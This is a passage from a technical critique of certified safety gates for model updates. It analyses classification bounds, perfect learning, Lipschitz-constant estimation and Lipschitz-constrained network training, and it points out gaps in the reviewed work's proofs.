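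Now suppose the test measures only |θ − 0.5|, the distance from the limit. The values 0.3 and 0.7 both give a reading of 0.2, although one is safe and the other is not. Good and bad updates produce every reading equally often, so the true-positive rate always equals the false acceptance rate. For example, accepting readings above 0.1 accepts 80% of both groups. The test can therefore avoid false acceptances only by rejecting every update.

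Measurement error can have the same effect. If an instrument measures θ with an error of at most 0.05, a reading below 0.45 must come from a good update, so a test can accept those readings with no false acceptances. If all errors between −0.05 and 0.05 are equally likely, this test accepts 90% of the good updates. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, a bad update can produce any reading, however small the typical error, so any test that accepts some good updates has a false acceptance rate above zero.

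### A limit for tests that see overlapping evidence

Scrivens's case against learned gates assumes that good updates have zero probability in any region where bad updates do. Under this overlap assumption, a gate with a false acceptance rate of zero also has a true-positive rate of zero. Scrivens also gives an upper bound on the true-positive rate when δ is small but positive.

The proof uses the likelihood ratio, ℓ, which is how many times more probable a case is among good cases than among bad ones. Let 1_A equal 1 for accepted cases and 0 for rejected ones. The true-positive rate is then the average of ℓ × 1_A over the bad cases, since multiplying by ℓ converts bad-case probabilities into good-case probabilities. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, gives for any α > 1

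TPR ≤ (average of ℓ^α)^(1/α) × (average of 1_A)^(1 − 1/α).

Both averages are over bad cases, so the average of 1_A is δ. Writing C for the first factor and β for 1 − 1/α gives

TPR ≤ C × δ^β.

C depends only on the two distributions and α, so the bound holds for every test that uses this evidence. The bound is informative only if C is finite, so the theorem also assumes that very large likelihood ratios are rare enough.

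Suppose the test sees one score per update. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for bad updates and mean 1 for good ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for a given δ accepts the cases with the highest likelihood ratios, which here are all scores above a cut-off. For δ = 0.01 the cut-off is 2.33, and about 9% of good updates score higher. Hölder's bound with α = 3 (so that C ≈ 2.72 and β = 2/3) gives an upper limit of 12.6%. Raising the cut-off increases the acceptance rate of good updates relative to that of bad ones, but bad updates still have a positive probability of scoring above any cut-off.

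### What happens over many updates

Scrivens applies the bound to an endless series of updates. The gate must have unbounded utility, meaning that its true-positive rates have an infinite sum, and bounded risk, meaning that its false acceptance rates have a finite sum. Bounded risk rules out any constant false acceptance rate above zero, because even a tiny one will eventually let a bad update through if bad updates keep coming.

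Suppose a developer tightens the gate so that δ at step n is at most c/n^p, with p above 1. The true-positive rate is then at most C × c^β × n^(−pβ), which has a finite sum over n whenever pβ is above 1. For p = 2, any β above 1/2 is enough. With the normal distributions above and δ = 0.01/n², the true-positive rates sum to less than 0.46 over infinitely many steps, so the expected number of acceptances would be less than one even if a good update arrived at every step.

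The companion paper's theorem covers only false acceptance rates that fall at least as fast as c/n^p, although the paper's introduction states that no classifier can meet both conditions when the distributions overlap. The theorem does not cover δ = 1/(n ln² n) from step 3 onwards. These rates sum to about 1.07, so the risk is bounded. For the same normal distributions, the best test's true-positive rate is roughly proportional to δ × e^√(2 ln n). The exponential factor eventually outgrows ln² n, so the true-positive rate eventually stays above 1/n. Since the sum of 1/n is infinite, this optimal classifier meets both conditions.

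Scrivens concedes that the impossibility result does not hold for such slowly falling rates, but correctly answers that the sum of the true-positive rates still grows very slowly. In this example, it reaches only about 15 over the first million steps.

A separate theorem gives the exact maximum for a finite number of steps. Let N be the number of steps, B the total of the false acceptance rates, and TPR*(δ) the highest true-positive rate that any test can reach at a given δ. The highest possible sum of true-positive rates is

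N × TPR*(B/N).

Each increase in δ raises the true-positive rate by less than the last, so it is best to spread the risk evenly, with B/N at each step. The table shows the formula's results for the two normal distributions with a total risk of 1.

| Steps (N) | δ at each step | Highest TPR at each step | Highest sum of TPRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 9.2% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.33% | 33 |
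| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0087% | 87 |

If one good and one bad update arrived at each of a million steps, the best gate would accept about 87 good updates and one bad one, on average. That is less than three times as many good updates as it would accept in 10,000 steps, even though there are 100 times as many steps.

Scrivens contrasts the 87 with the 500,000 for a ball that accepts half of the good updates at every step. This comparison favours the ball, because Scrivens gets acceptance rates that high only by shrinking the updates to suit it. In the run with 500 accepted updates, a gate that accepted everything would have had the same record. Scrivens's exceptions to the theory do include systems with safety margins so large that they need no gate.

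### The claim that the exponent is optimal

Scrivens also claims that no bound with an exponent larger than β can hold in general, but the normal distributions that Scrivens uses as support don't rule out a larger exponent. For a separation of one standard deviation, the claimed best exponent is 2/3. As δ shrinks, however, the best test's true-positive rate falls almost in proportion to δ, which is faster than δ^(2/3). A bound with exponent 0.9 also holds for these distributions, with C equal to about 90.

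A different example does show that the exponent cannot be improved when α and the limit on C are fixed. Let α = 2, which gives an exponent of 1/2, and suppose a region contains 0.01% of the bad cases and 1% of the good ones. A test that accepts only this region has δ = 0.0001 and a true-positive rate of 0.01, which equals √δ. The same construction works for every smaller δ, and C never exceeds √2, so no bound with a larger exponent and a single fixed constant can cover all these cases. The claim is therefore right under these conditions, although the argument offered for it fails.

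### Is verification really different from classification?

Scrivens concludes from these results that a verifier, such as the ball verifier, can have δ = 0 and a positive true-positive rate. A classifier cannot, according to a proposition in the theory, because under the overlap assumption any classifier with δ = 0 has a true-positive rate of zero.

These two statements cannot both hold for tests that use the same information. The ball verifier takes a set of parameters and returns "accept" or "reject", so it is a binary classifier. If the ball contains some good updates and no bad ones, it is a region that the overlap assumption rules out. Scrivens considers whether several classifiers voting together could escape the bound, and answers that the bound constrains any binary decision rule, which includes the ball verifier.

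The overlap assumption fails in the robot experiment even without the ball. Scrivens used a deterministic oracle with fixed random seeds, so the same parameters always get the same verdict. Every controller is therefore either safe or unsafe, and the set of safe controllers has probability 1 among good updates and 0 among bad ones. This makes C infinite, so the bound places no limit on the true-positive rate. The oracle itself is a slow test with no false acceptances and a true-positive rate of 100%.

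Scrivens accepts that the theory does not cover perfectly separable distributions, but says that they arise only when the safety boundary lies outside the range of the proposed updates. The one-number example contradicts this, because its boundary, 0.5, lies in the middle of the range and no value of θ is both safe and unsafe.

The distance between two groups' means does not show whether the groups overlap, although Scrivens also presents such distances as evidence of overlap. In three simulated robots, the means of the good and bad groups were only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations apart. If these figures described two normal distributions, the ceiling for a million steps with a total risk of 1 would fall from 87 to less than 2. But groups with the same mean can be completely separate. For example, if θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and is safe within 0.5 of zero,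 both groups have a mean of zero. A ball of radius 0.4 around zero still accepts 80% of the good updates and none of the bad ones.

Overlap can arise when a test receives only a summary of the parameters. Some of Scrivens's classifiers received not the 240 parameters of each controller but 13 numbers summarizing them, such as the sizes of the weight matrices and the average of all the parameters. A safe and an unsafe controller can have the same 13 numbers, just as 0.3 and 0.7 are the same distance from 0.5. If "classification" means judging by such summaries, the proposition is consistent, but it compares tests that receive different information. Other classifiers in the same experiments received all 240 parameters, so overlap cannot explain their errors.

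A random oracle would also create overlap. If each check used fresh trials and every controller had some chance of failing, the same parameters could pass one check and fail another. Neither a ball verifier nor even a test with access to every parameter could then avoid false acceptances.

Scrivens argues that whether a ball verifier has zero false acceptances depends on whether the Lipschitz constant L is valid, an engineering question that evidence can settle, whereas a classifier's errors are mathematically necessary. This distinction holds for classifiers given overlapping evidence, but errors are not necessary for a test that uses the exact parameters.

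The ball's advantage comes from combining the exact parameters with a known Lipschitz constant L. A gate trained on all 240 parameters receives the same information about each update, but its labelled examples do not prove anything about the controllers between them. A valid L makes such proofs possible because it limits how quickly safety can change with the parameters.

### Predicting only where every consistent rule agrees

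We can guarantee zero errors from labelled examples if we also know something about the rule that produced the labels. El-Yaniv and Wiener worked out how much a classifier can then cover, and called the zero-error case perfect learning.

Suppose again that updates lie between 0 and 1, and that those below some threshold are known to be safe and all others unsafe, but the threshold itself is unknown. The highest safe example is 0.47 and the lowest unsafe one is 0.52. Every threshold that fits the examples is above 0.47 and at most 0.52, so updates up to 0.47 are safe under all of them. A test that accepts exactly these updates has no false acceptances. If the true threshold is 0.5, it accepts 94% of the safe updates.

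The general method starts with a set of possible rules, F, that contains the true one. It discards every rule that conflicts with a labelled example, then predicts only where all the remaining rules agree. The true rule always remains, so every prediction is correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other method that guarantees zero errors can cover more. Where two remaining rules disagree, either could be the true one, so any prediction might be wrong.

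When F is finite, there is also a guarantee on coverage. With m independent examples, the method covers at least

1 − (|F| × ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / m

of new cases, with probability at least 1 − η. Here |F| is the number of rules, or the number of possible inputs if that is smaller. For 100 rules and 1,000 examples, coverage is at least 92.8% with 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples the figure rises to 99.3%, while with 70 examples the formula guarantees nothing.

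The proof is based on counting groups of rules. If the rules in a group all agree on at most a share 1 − ε of cases, the whole group can survive only if all m examples fall where they agree, because any other example would eliminate at least one rule. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^|F| groups, so the probability that at least one such group survives is at most 2^|F| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to η and solving for ε gives the formula.

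The number of examples needed for a given coverage grows in proportion to the number of rules. In ordinary learning, which allows a few errors, the number of examples needed for the corresponding guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this difference is unavoidable in the worst case, up to constant factors.

With infinitely many rules, coverage can be zero. In one example, the rules are all the straight lines that divide a plane into two classes, and the data lie on two facing curved arcs. The region where all lines consistent with the labelled points agree on a class lies inside a polygon whose corners are labelled points on one arc. The polygon touches the arc only at those corners, so a new point almost never falls inside it, however many examples the learner has.

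This does not happen with thresholds, even though there are infinitely many of them. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, explains the difference with the star number. This is the largest number of points that can be chosen, along with a starting rule, so that for each point some other rule in the set disagrees with the starting rule there and agrees with it on the rest. For thresholds the star number is 2, because only the nearest point on each side of the threshold can change its label alone. For lines in a plane it is infinite, because a line can separate any one of a finite number of points on a circle from the others, however many there are. When the star number is finite, the share of cases on which the remaining rules disagree shrinks at least in proportion to 1/m, whatever the distribution of the data.

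Coverage can also be high for straight-line rules if the data are less awkward than the two arcs. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a useful coverage guarantee for data from a finite mixture of normal distributions. They also show how to apply the method efficiently without listing the rules. The learner adds each new point to the examples, first with one label and then with the other, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the classes. If a line exists both times, the consistent rules disagree about the point, so the learner abstains.

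### When labels are noisy

This guarantee requires the true rule to be in F and every label to follow it. A single wrong label can break it. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5, but someone labels an update of 0.6 as safe, and the lowest update labelled unsafe is 0.7. The learner discards the true threshold, and every remaining threshold classifies all updates up to 0.6 as safe. The test then accepts every update between 0.5 and 0.6, which is 20% of the unsafe ones.

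Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, studies threshold rules with random label errors. The main difficulty is deciding when to update, because the learner can no longer treat any single label as reliable evidence about the true rule. Abstaining is still useful with noisy labels, as Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) show in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. Under certain conditions, a learner that may abstain can match the performance of the best rule in the set, while the share of cases it rejects shrinks as examples accumulate. The best rule may itself make errors, so this result does not guarantee zero errors.

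Developers who can tolerate some errors usually work with a risk-coverage curve instead. They rank cases by a confidence score, accept those above a cut-off, and plot the error rate among accepted cases as the cut-off changes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes one standard goal, maximising coverage while keeping this error rate below a chosen limit.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ranked images by the network's highest output probability and chose a cut-off for answering that kept the error rate on answered images within a target, with 99.9% confidence. Their CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it answered every time. With a target of 1%, it answered for 78.6% of test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 3%, it answered for 89.7% and was wrong on 2.6%. These guarantees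 limit the average error rate but still allow individual mistakes, which perfect learning does not.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with an ideal ranking that places every correct prediction above every wrong one. With that ranking, a classifier with 93.5% accuracy could cover 93.5% of cases without an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv's network had about this accuracy, so its confidence scores ranked many correct predictions below wrong ones.

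The ideal ranking assumes noise-free labels. For noisy labels, Rabanser and Papernot include a term for errors that no classifier can avoid, because the input does not determine the label. If every input has a 3% chance of an unpredictable wrong label, the measured error rate cannot fall below 3% at any coverage above zero. If only some inputs are ambiguous, a classifier that can identify them can abstain on them and have a lower error rate on the rest.

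### The ball as an agreement region

A ball verifier follows the same principle as perfect learning, but with a different set of rules. Let s(θ) be the smallest distance between controller θ and an obstacle, so θ is safe when s(θ) is positive. The developer has measured s(θ₀) = m and knows that s is Lipschitz with constant L. Infinitely many functions satisfy both conditions.

Inside the ball, every function that fits both facts is positive, by the inequality that proves the ball's guarantee, so the controller is safe. From the edge of the ball outwards, the two facts don't determine whether the controller is safe. They fit a function that equals m everywhere, which makes it safe, but also one that starts at m and falls by L for each unit of distance, which makes it unsafe.

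The ball is therefore the largest region that m and L alone can certify. Accepting more updates without risking a false acceptance requires more information, such as a smaller valid L, separate constants for different directions, or a measured margin at another centre.

Coverage depends on how many updates fall within the radius. The finite-set coverage formula does not apply, because infinitely many functions fit. The requirement that L be valid replaces the requirement that F contain the true rule.

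## Finding a valid Lipschitz constant

A ball verifier is sound only if its L is a true upper bound, because an L that is too small makes the ball too large. An unnecessarily large L is safe but reduces acceptances. If L doubles, an input needs twice the margin to pass, and the longest parameter update that can pass is half as long.

The share of cases accepted can fall much faster than the radius. In Scrivens's run with 500 accepted robot updates, a typical update was about 70% as long as the radius. Doubling L would have halved the radius, making a typical update 40% longer than the radius, and the verifier would have accepted practically none of the updates.

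The ideal L is the smallest valid one, but Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing it exactly is NP-hard. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Jordan and Dimakis that rules out efficient approximation in general, assuming certain logic problems take exponential time. Practical methods therefore look for an upper bound reasonably close to the smallest valid constant.

### Multiplying the layers

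The simplest upper bound comes from bounding each layer separately. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which can lengthen a change in the input by at most a factor of W's spectral norm (its largest singular value). ReLU never lengthens a change. If one layer at most doubles a change and the next at most triples it, the two together multiply it by at most 6. The product of all the layers' constants is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

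This product can be far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 2 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 2. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But the whole network multiplies each coordinate by 0.2, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0.2. A verifier that used the product would certify a radius 20 times too small. Adding ReLU between the layers changes neither the product nor the true constant.

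The looseness compounds with depth. For networks with 128 units per layer, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* gives the product as 67 for 5 layers, 3 × 10¹⁰ for 30 layers and 4 × 10²¹ for 60 layers.

The product must also include the Lipschitz constant of each activation function. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid function has a constant of 1/4. Earlier work used 1, which is valid but four times too large at every sigmoid layer. Using a constant that is too small is more dangerous, because the result is no longer a proved bound. For example, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13. If a developer uses 1 instead in a network with 12 GELU layers, the product is 4.3 times smaller than the proof requires.

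SeqLip, a method by Virmaux and Scaman, reduces the looseness by checking how well the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up. For the two-layer example, its formula gives 1.28 instead of 4. A shortcut divides the product by π for each pair of neighbouring layers, but it assumes these directions are random and independent. Luo and colleagues point out that they are not independent in real networks, so the shortcut gives only an estimate.

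Another solution is to build the network so that every layer has a constant of 1, which makes the product 1 at any depth.

### Semidefinite programs

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, analyses all the layers together. It uses the fact that a ReLU unit has a slope between 0 and 1. If the unit's input changes by v and its output by z, then z lies between 0 and v, so z × (v − z) is never negative.

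LipSDP gives each unit a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and looks for the largest F such that

(input change)² − F × (output change)² ≥ sum of λ × z × (v − z)

for all possible values of the changes. The right-hand side is never negative, so the output change is at most the input change divided by √F. This makes L = 1/√F a valid constant. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

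In the two-layer example with ReLU, the first coordinate has v = 2x and an output change of 0.1z, where x is the input change. The condition becomes

x² − 2λxz + (λ − 0.01F)z² ≥ 0,

which holds for all x and z if λ² ≤ λ − 0.01F. The best multiplier is λ = 0.5, which gives F = 25 and L = 0.2. The second coordinate gives the same F with λ = 200, so LipSDP finds the true constant exactly. A less demanding version uses the same λ for every unit in a layer. Here it gives L ≈ 2.0, because no single multiplier suits both units.

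LipSDP's bound can be far smaller than the product in deep networks. On a random network with 30 layers of 100 units, the product was 28,052, while LipSDP gave 0.78, even though the researchers had to split the network into ten-layer pieces to make the computation feasible. The drawback is that LipSDP's running time grows quickly with depth. With 60 units per layer, it took 4 seconds for 5 layers and 417 seconds for 25. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* replaces the single large problem with a small one for each layer. Its most accurate version took 36 seconds on the 25-layer network, and its fastest version, which uses a formula instead of a solver, took 0.3 seconds.

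A solver's answer is a valid bound only if it satisfies the condition, and rounding errors can make it violate the condition slightly. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* therefore checks the condition after solving each layer and switches to a simpler method if the check fails.

### Bounds that hold only near one input

Within a small region around one input, many ReLU units have a fixed slope, which is 0 if the unit's input stays negative throughout the region and 1 if it stays positive. Using these slopes gives a local L smaller than the global one.

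*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* computes local Lipschitz constants layer by layer. It calculates each unit's input at the centre of the region, then uses the constant for the preceding layers to bound how much that input can vary. This narrows the range of slopes the unit can have, which gives smaller constants for the next layer. For the 30-layer network whose product was 3 × 10¹⁰, the most accurate version gave a constant of 1.8 million in a region of radius 5, 0.009 at radius 0.04 and 0.0015 at radius 0.0003. The last figure equals the network's actual slope at the centre, so no valid constant could be smaller.

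A local constant L is valid only inside its region, so the certified radius is the smaller of the region's radius and m/(√2 × L). The table shows this for one handwritten-digit image with a margin m of 0.97.

| Radius of region | Local L | m/(√2 × L) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.96 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| 0.0313 | 47.47 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |
| 0.0156 | 34.92 | 0.0197 | 0.0156 |
| 0.0039 | 6.06 | 0.1134 | 0.0039 |

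The smallest region has by far the lowest constant but gives the smallest certified radius, because the certificate can't extend beyond the region. Since each certificate is valid, the verifier can try several regions and keep the largest certified radius. For this image, the largest is 0.0156, compared with 0.0029 using the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

The image comes from the experiment in which *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* raised the mean certified radius by a factor of 6.14. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and was trained with a penalty on steep slopes. The researchers computed local constants for 20 images in regions of eight sizes and compared the results with those from the product, 236.4.

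Most of the gain came from replacing 236.4 with 59.96, which makes every radius 3.9 times larger. The constant in the largest region was 59.96 for all 20 images, so this part of the gain hardly depended on local information. The smaller regions account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. The certified radii are still small. Attacks at a radius of 0.5 caused errors on only 4.25% of test images, so many predictions are probably stable far beyond their certified radii.

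### Estimates that are not upper bounds

A developer can also estimate L by sampling, as Scrivens did for the robot controller. The largest ratio of output change to input change in a sample is a lower bound on the smallest valid constant. Multiplying it by a safety factor gives a valid constant only if the factor is large enough to cover the unknown error.

The error can be large in high dimensions, because random directions rarely come close to the most sensitive one. For example, a linear function of 240 parameters with a true constant of 1 typically has a slope of about 0.065, or 1/√240, in a random direction. The largest slope in 250 random directions is about 0.19. Multiplying this by Scrivens's safety factor of 2.5 gives 0.48, so the ball would have about twice the valid radius. The robot's paths depend on its parameters in a more complicated way, so the error in its constant may be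 smaller or larger.

More sophisticated sampling has the same weakness. CLEVER, a method that Luo and colleagues describe, estimates the maximum slope near an input by sampling slopes there and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest ones. Other methods search for the steepest slope by gradient ascent. Both approaches can miss a small, steep region, so neither gives an upper bound.

Power iteration, a standard method for estimating a layer's spectral norm, gives a value that is too small if it is stopped early. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose, which gradually turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. After each round, the estimate is the amount of stretching in the current direction, so it approaches the spectral norm from below. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close together.

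For example, suppose W multiplies one coordinate by 2 and the other by 1.9, and the starting vector is (0.1, 0.995). After ten rounds the estimate is 1.907 instead of 2. In a linear network with ten such layers, the true constant is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but the product of the estimates is about 635, so the certified radius would be 61% too large.

A full singular value decomposition is a sound replacement, apart from tiny rounding errors that a developer can cover by rounding up. It computes all the singular values of W directly. This takes too long to repeat at every training step, but a verifier needs it only once, after training. Brau and colleagues note that it also works for convolutional layers.

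They also describe AOL, which rescales a layer so that its spectral norm is at most 1. The same calculation gives a quick upper bound on the spectral norm of any matrix W. The bound is the square root of the largest row sum of absolute values in WᵀW. For a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), it is 1.73, slightly above the true norm of 1.62.

### Sampled and analytical constants for the robot

Besides the sampled constant for the 240-parameter robot controller, Scrivens reports two analytical constants for a controller of this size. Gronwall's inequality, which limits how fast a small difference can grow over time, gives 3,227. An analysis of how sensitive the robot's path is to each parameter gives 112. The table shows the radius each constant would give with the first controller's margin of 0.326.

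| Source of L | L | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled slope | 17.8 | 0.0183 |
| Sampled slope × 2.5 | 44.57 | 0.0073 |
| Sensitivity along the path | 112 | 0.0029 |
| Gronwall's inequality | 3,227 | 0.0001 |

Scrivens describes the analytical constants as 378 and 13 times "conservative". These ratios imply a sampled constant of about 8.5, so they probably refer to a different controller from the one with the slope of 17.8. They also do not show that the analytical constants are too large, because a sampled slope is only a lower bound on the true constant, and sampling may have missed the most sensitive directions.

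The results for larger controllers are equally ambiguous. As controllers grew from 84 to 17,408 parameters, the sampled constant stayed between 6 and 12, while the path-sensitivity constant rose from 54 to 6,533. The true constant could be growing even if the sampled one is not, because random directions are less likely to reveal the worst case when there are more parameters.

The Gronwall formula, as printed, is not a valid bound for the ball. It bounds the change in the force that the controller applies, but the proof needs a bound on the change in the robot's path. It also multiplies everything by the size of the output weights, so the bound is zero when those weights are all zero, even though an update that makes them non-zero can change the force.

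The path-sensitivity method follows the original robot and computes, at each moment, how quickly its state would change with each parameter. This gives the slope at the centre of the ball, θ₀, but the slope may be steeper elsewhere in the ball. Suppose a path shifts by θ + 50θ² when a single parameter changes by θ. The shift reaches a margin of 0.3 when θ is only 0.068, but the slope at the centre, which is 1, would suggest a radius of 0.3.

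To cover the whole ball, a developer must also limit how fast the slope can change. If the slope is L₀ at the centre and grows by at most H per unit of distance, a valid radius r satisfies

L₀ × r + ½ × H × r² = m.

In the example, L₀ = 1 and H = 100, which gives the correct radius of 0.068. Another option is to compute a range for the sensitivities that holds for every controller in the ball, much as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* does for inputs.

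Scrivens gives no such argument, but calls the constants provable and the resulting zeros "unconditional". The radius of 0.0021, described earlier as proved, comes from one of these constants, so it has the same gap. The gap may not matter much in practice, because the balls are so small. With L₀ = 112 and a margin of 0.326, a steadily rising slope would have to triple within a distance of 0.0015 to halve the valid radius. Until someone proves that this cannot happen, the zeros hold only if the estimated constant is a true upper bound.

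In Scrivens's tests on ReLU controllers, the path-sensitivity constant was 45.7 for four networks of different sizes, but the sampled constants for two of them were 60.0 and 63.7. If the sampled constants are measured slopes, 45.7 is not an upper bound for those two networks. If they already include the safety factor of 2.5, the measured slopes were about 24 and 25, which is consistent with a bound of 45.7.

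### Why transformers are difficult

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on products of pairs of tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged.

Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant because its output can change arbitrarily fast as its inputs change. Suppose there are three tokens, the single numbers s, R and −R, and all the layer's parameters are 1. The weight that the first token gives to each token is then proportional to e raised to the product of the two. When s is 0, all three weights are equal and the first output is 0. If s rises slightly, weight moves from −R to R, and the first output increases at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3. This rate is 67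 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be as large as we like, no single L bounds the rate for all inputs.

Attention does have a local Lipschitz constant when token size is bounded. Luo and colleagues cite a bound from Castin and colleagues that grows roughly with the square of the token size and the square root of the number of tokens.

Layer normalisation limits the size of the tokens. It shifts and rescales the numbers in each token to have mean 0 and standard deviation about 1, then usually applies a fixed rescaling. When it comes before attention, as in many transformers, R is bounded, and layer normalisation and attention together have a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens.

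But normalisation can amplify small changes. If the numbers in a token are almost equal, dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies any difference between them. Implementations add a small constant, ε, to the variance before taking the square root, which limits the amplification to about 1/√ε. For ε = 0.00001, this limit is about 316, and a product over the layers includes this factor for every normalisation step.

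Researchers have also changed the architecture. One approach computes attention weights from distances between tokens instead of products, and LipsFormer replaces every component that lacks a Lipschitz constant, including layer normalisation. Brau and colleagues still know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

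### A missing factor in the bound for language models

Scrivens proposes a bound for parameter balls in transformers updated with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, A and B, to some of them. This greatly reduces the number of parameters that change, but an update in an early layer still affects every later layer.

Scrivens's derivation takes this into account. If the adapter in layer k changes by d_k and has a constant L_k, the change in the model's output is at most the sum over all layers of

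L_k × d_k × (the product of the constants of all later layers).

The proposition based on this derivation leaves out the last factor and requires only that the sum of L_k × d_k be at most m. Scrivens's radii for four models leave it out too. They match 0.3/(K × L_k), where K is the number of layers. This formula divides a margin of 0.3 equally between the layers and assumes that later layers never amplify a change.

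Scrivens calls the bound "non-vacuous" because each radius leaves room for at least two training steps. The last column below shows the largest average constant the later layers could have while the first layer's ball still has room for one step.

| Model | Layers (K) | L_k | Reported radius | Reported steps | Largest average constant for one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 2 | 259.7 | 0.00058 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
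| Small | 6 | 165.2 | 0.00030 | 6.1 | 1.44 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 142.5 | 0.00018 | 3.5 | 1.12 |
| Qwen-7B | 28 | 94.0 | 0.00011 | 2.3 | 1.03 |

The standard bounds for transformer layers are far above 1.03. Each layer contains two steps that add a computed change to their input, and the usual bound for such a step is 1 plus the computation's Lipschitz constant. To keep the layer's bound at 1.03 in Qwen-7B, both computations would need constants of about 0.015, but each begins with a normalisation that may amplify changes by a factor of 316. If each later layer had a constant of 2, the first layer's radius would shrink by a factor of 2,048 in GPT-2 and 134 million in Qwen-7B.

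The formula for L_k leaves out other factors that appear in the derivation. One is the size of A and B. Because the adapter multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other. Another is the squared length of the normalised input, which is about 768 for a single GPT-2 token before any further rescaling. The reported radii would therefore need correction even for a one-layer model.

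The step counts are also optimistic, since they are based on a step length of 0.00005. This is the learning rate Scrivens used to fine-tune a Qwen model, but the optimiser, AdamW, can move every parameter by about that much in a single step. With roughly 45,000 adapter parameters per layer, a step could be about 0.01 long, around 90 times the reported radius.

The description "non-vacuous" is therefore unsupported. The radii are positive, but the derivation does not show that the balls contain only safe models, and a corrected bound could make the balls too small for even one useful step. Scrivens acknowledges that computing suitable constants for large language models is an open problem, and used sampled slopes with a safety factor of 5 in the language-model experiments.

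## Training networks so that more inputs can be certified

Even with a perfect Lipschitz constant, a verifier could certify few of an ordinary network's predictions, because most of them are unstable. Chiron and colleagues trained a standard image classifier that got 92.95% of CIFAR-10 test images right. Its accuracy fell to 0.28% under attack at an l2 radius of 0.5, so no sound verifier could certify more than 0.28% of the test images as both correct and stable at that radius.

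To enlarge the certified radii, a developer has to limit the network's Lipschitz constant L during training, so that the network learns a decision boundary farther from the images. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any network's scores by L gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1 without changing its predictions. Like any rescaling of a finished network, this leaves the certified radii unchanged.

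Developers usually build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that 1 is a valid L for the whole network, and then train the network for large margins.

### From dividing weights to orthogonal layers

The simplest way to give a layer a constant of 1 is to divide its weight matrix by its spectral norm. This is valid if the norm is exact or an upper bound, but it can waste most of the margin. In the earlier example of two layers that each shrink what the other stretches, dividing both weight matrices by 2 lowers the product of their constants from 4 to 1 and the true constant from 0.2 to 0.05, so the certified radii are still 20 times smaller than the true constant would allow.

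Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste because they preserve the length of every vector. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix. The squared length of Wx is then xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx, which is the squared length of x. A stack of such layers preserves the size of any change to its input, so the bound of 1 is exact.

Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal by itself. One early remedy adds a penalty to the loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from I. Brau and colleagues note that in practice this only brings W close to orthogonal, so L may end up slightly above 1. A stricter remedy is a formula that turns any square matrix θ into an orthogonal one, such as the Cayley transform:

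W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ.

If θ has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.7, 3), then A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and W is the rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Training can change θ freely because every θ gives an orthogonal W.

Convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights (a kernel) at every position in an image, need more complicated formulas. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, includes many of these layers and reports that its versions run about 10% slower than ordinary convolutions on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

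### Why ReLU loses margin

Suppose a network has to compute |x|, perhaps because one class lies near zero and the other lies on both sides of it. With ReLU, the natural way is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is √2. The last layer adds two numbers, and its constant is also √2. Scaling both layers so that their constants are 1 divides the output by 2, and the network computes |x|/2. Every margin and every certified radius is then half what it could be.

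An activation called MinMax, or GroupSort with groups of two, sorts each pair of numbers instead, so it turns (x, −x) into (|x|, −|x|). With both layers again scaled to a Lipschitz constant of 1, subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly |x|. Sorting preserves a vector's length because it only reorders the numbers.

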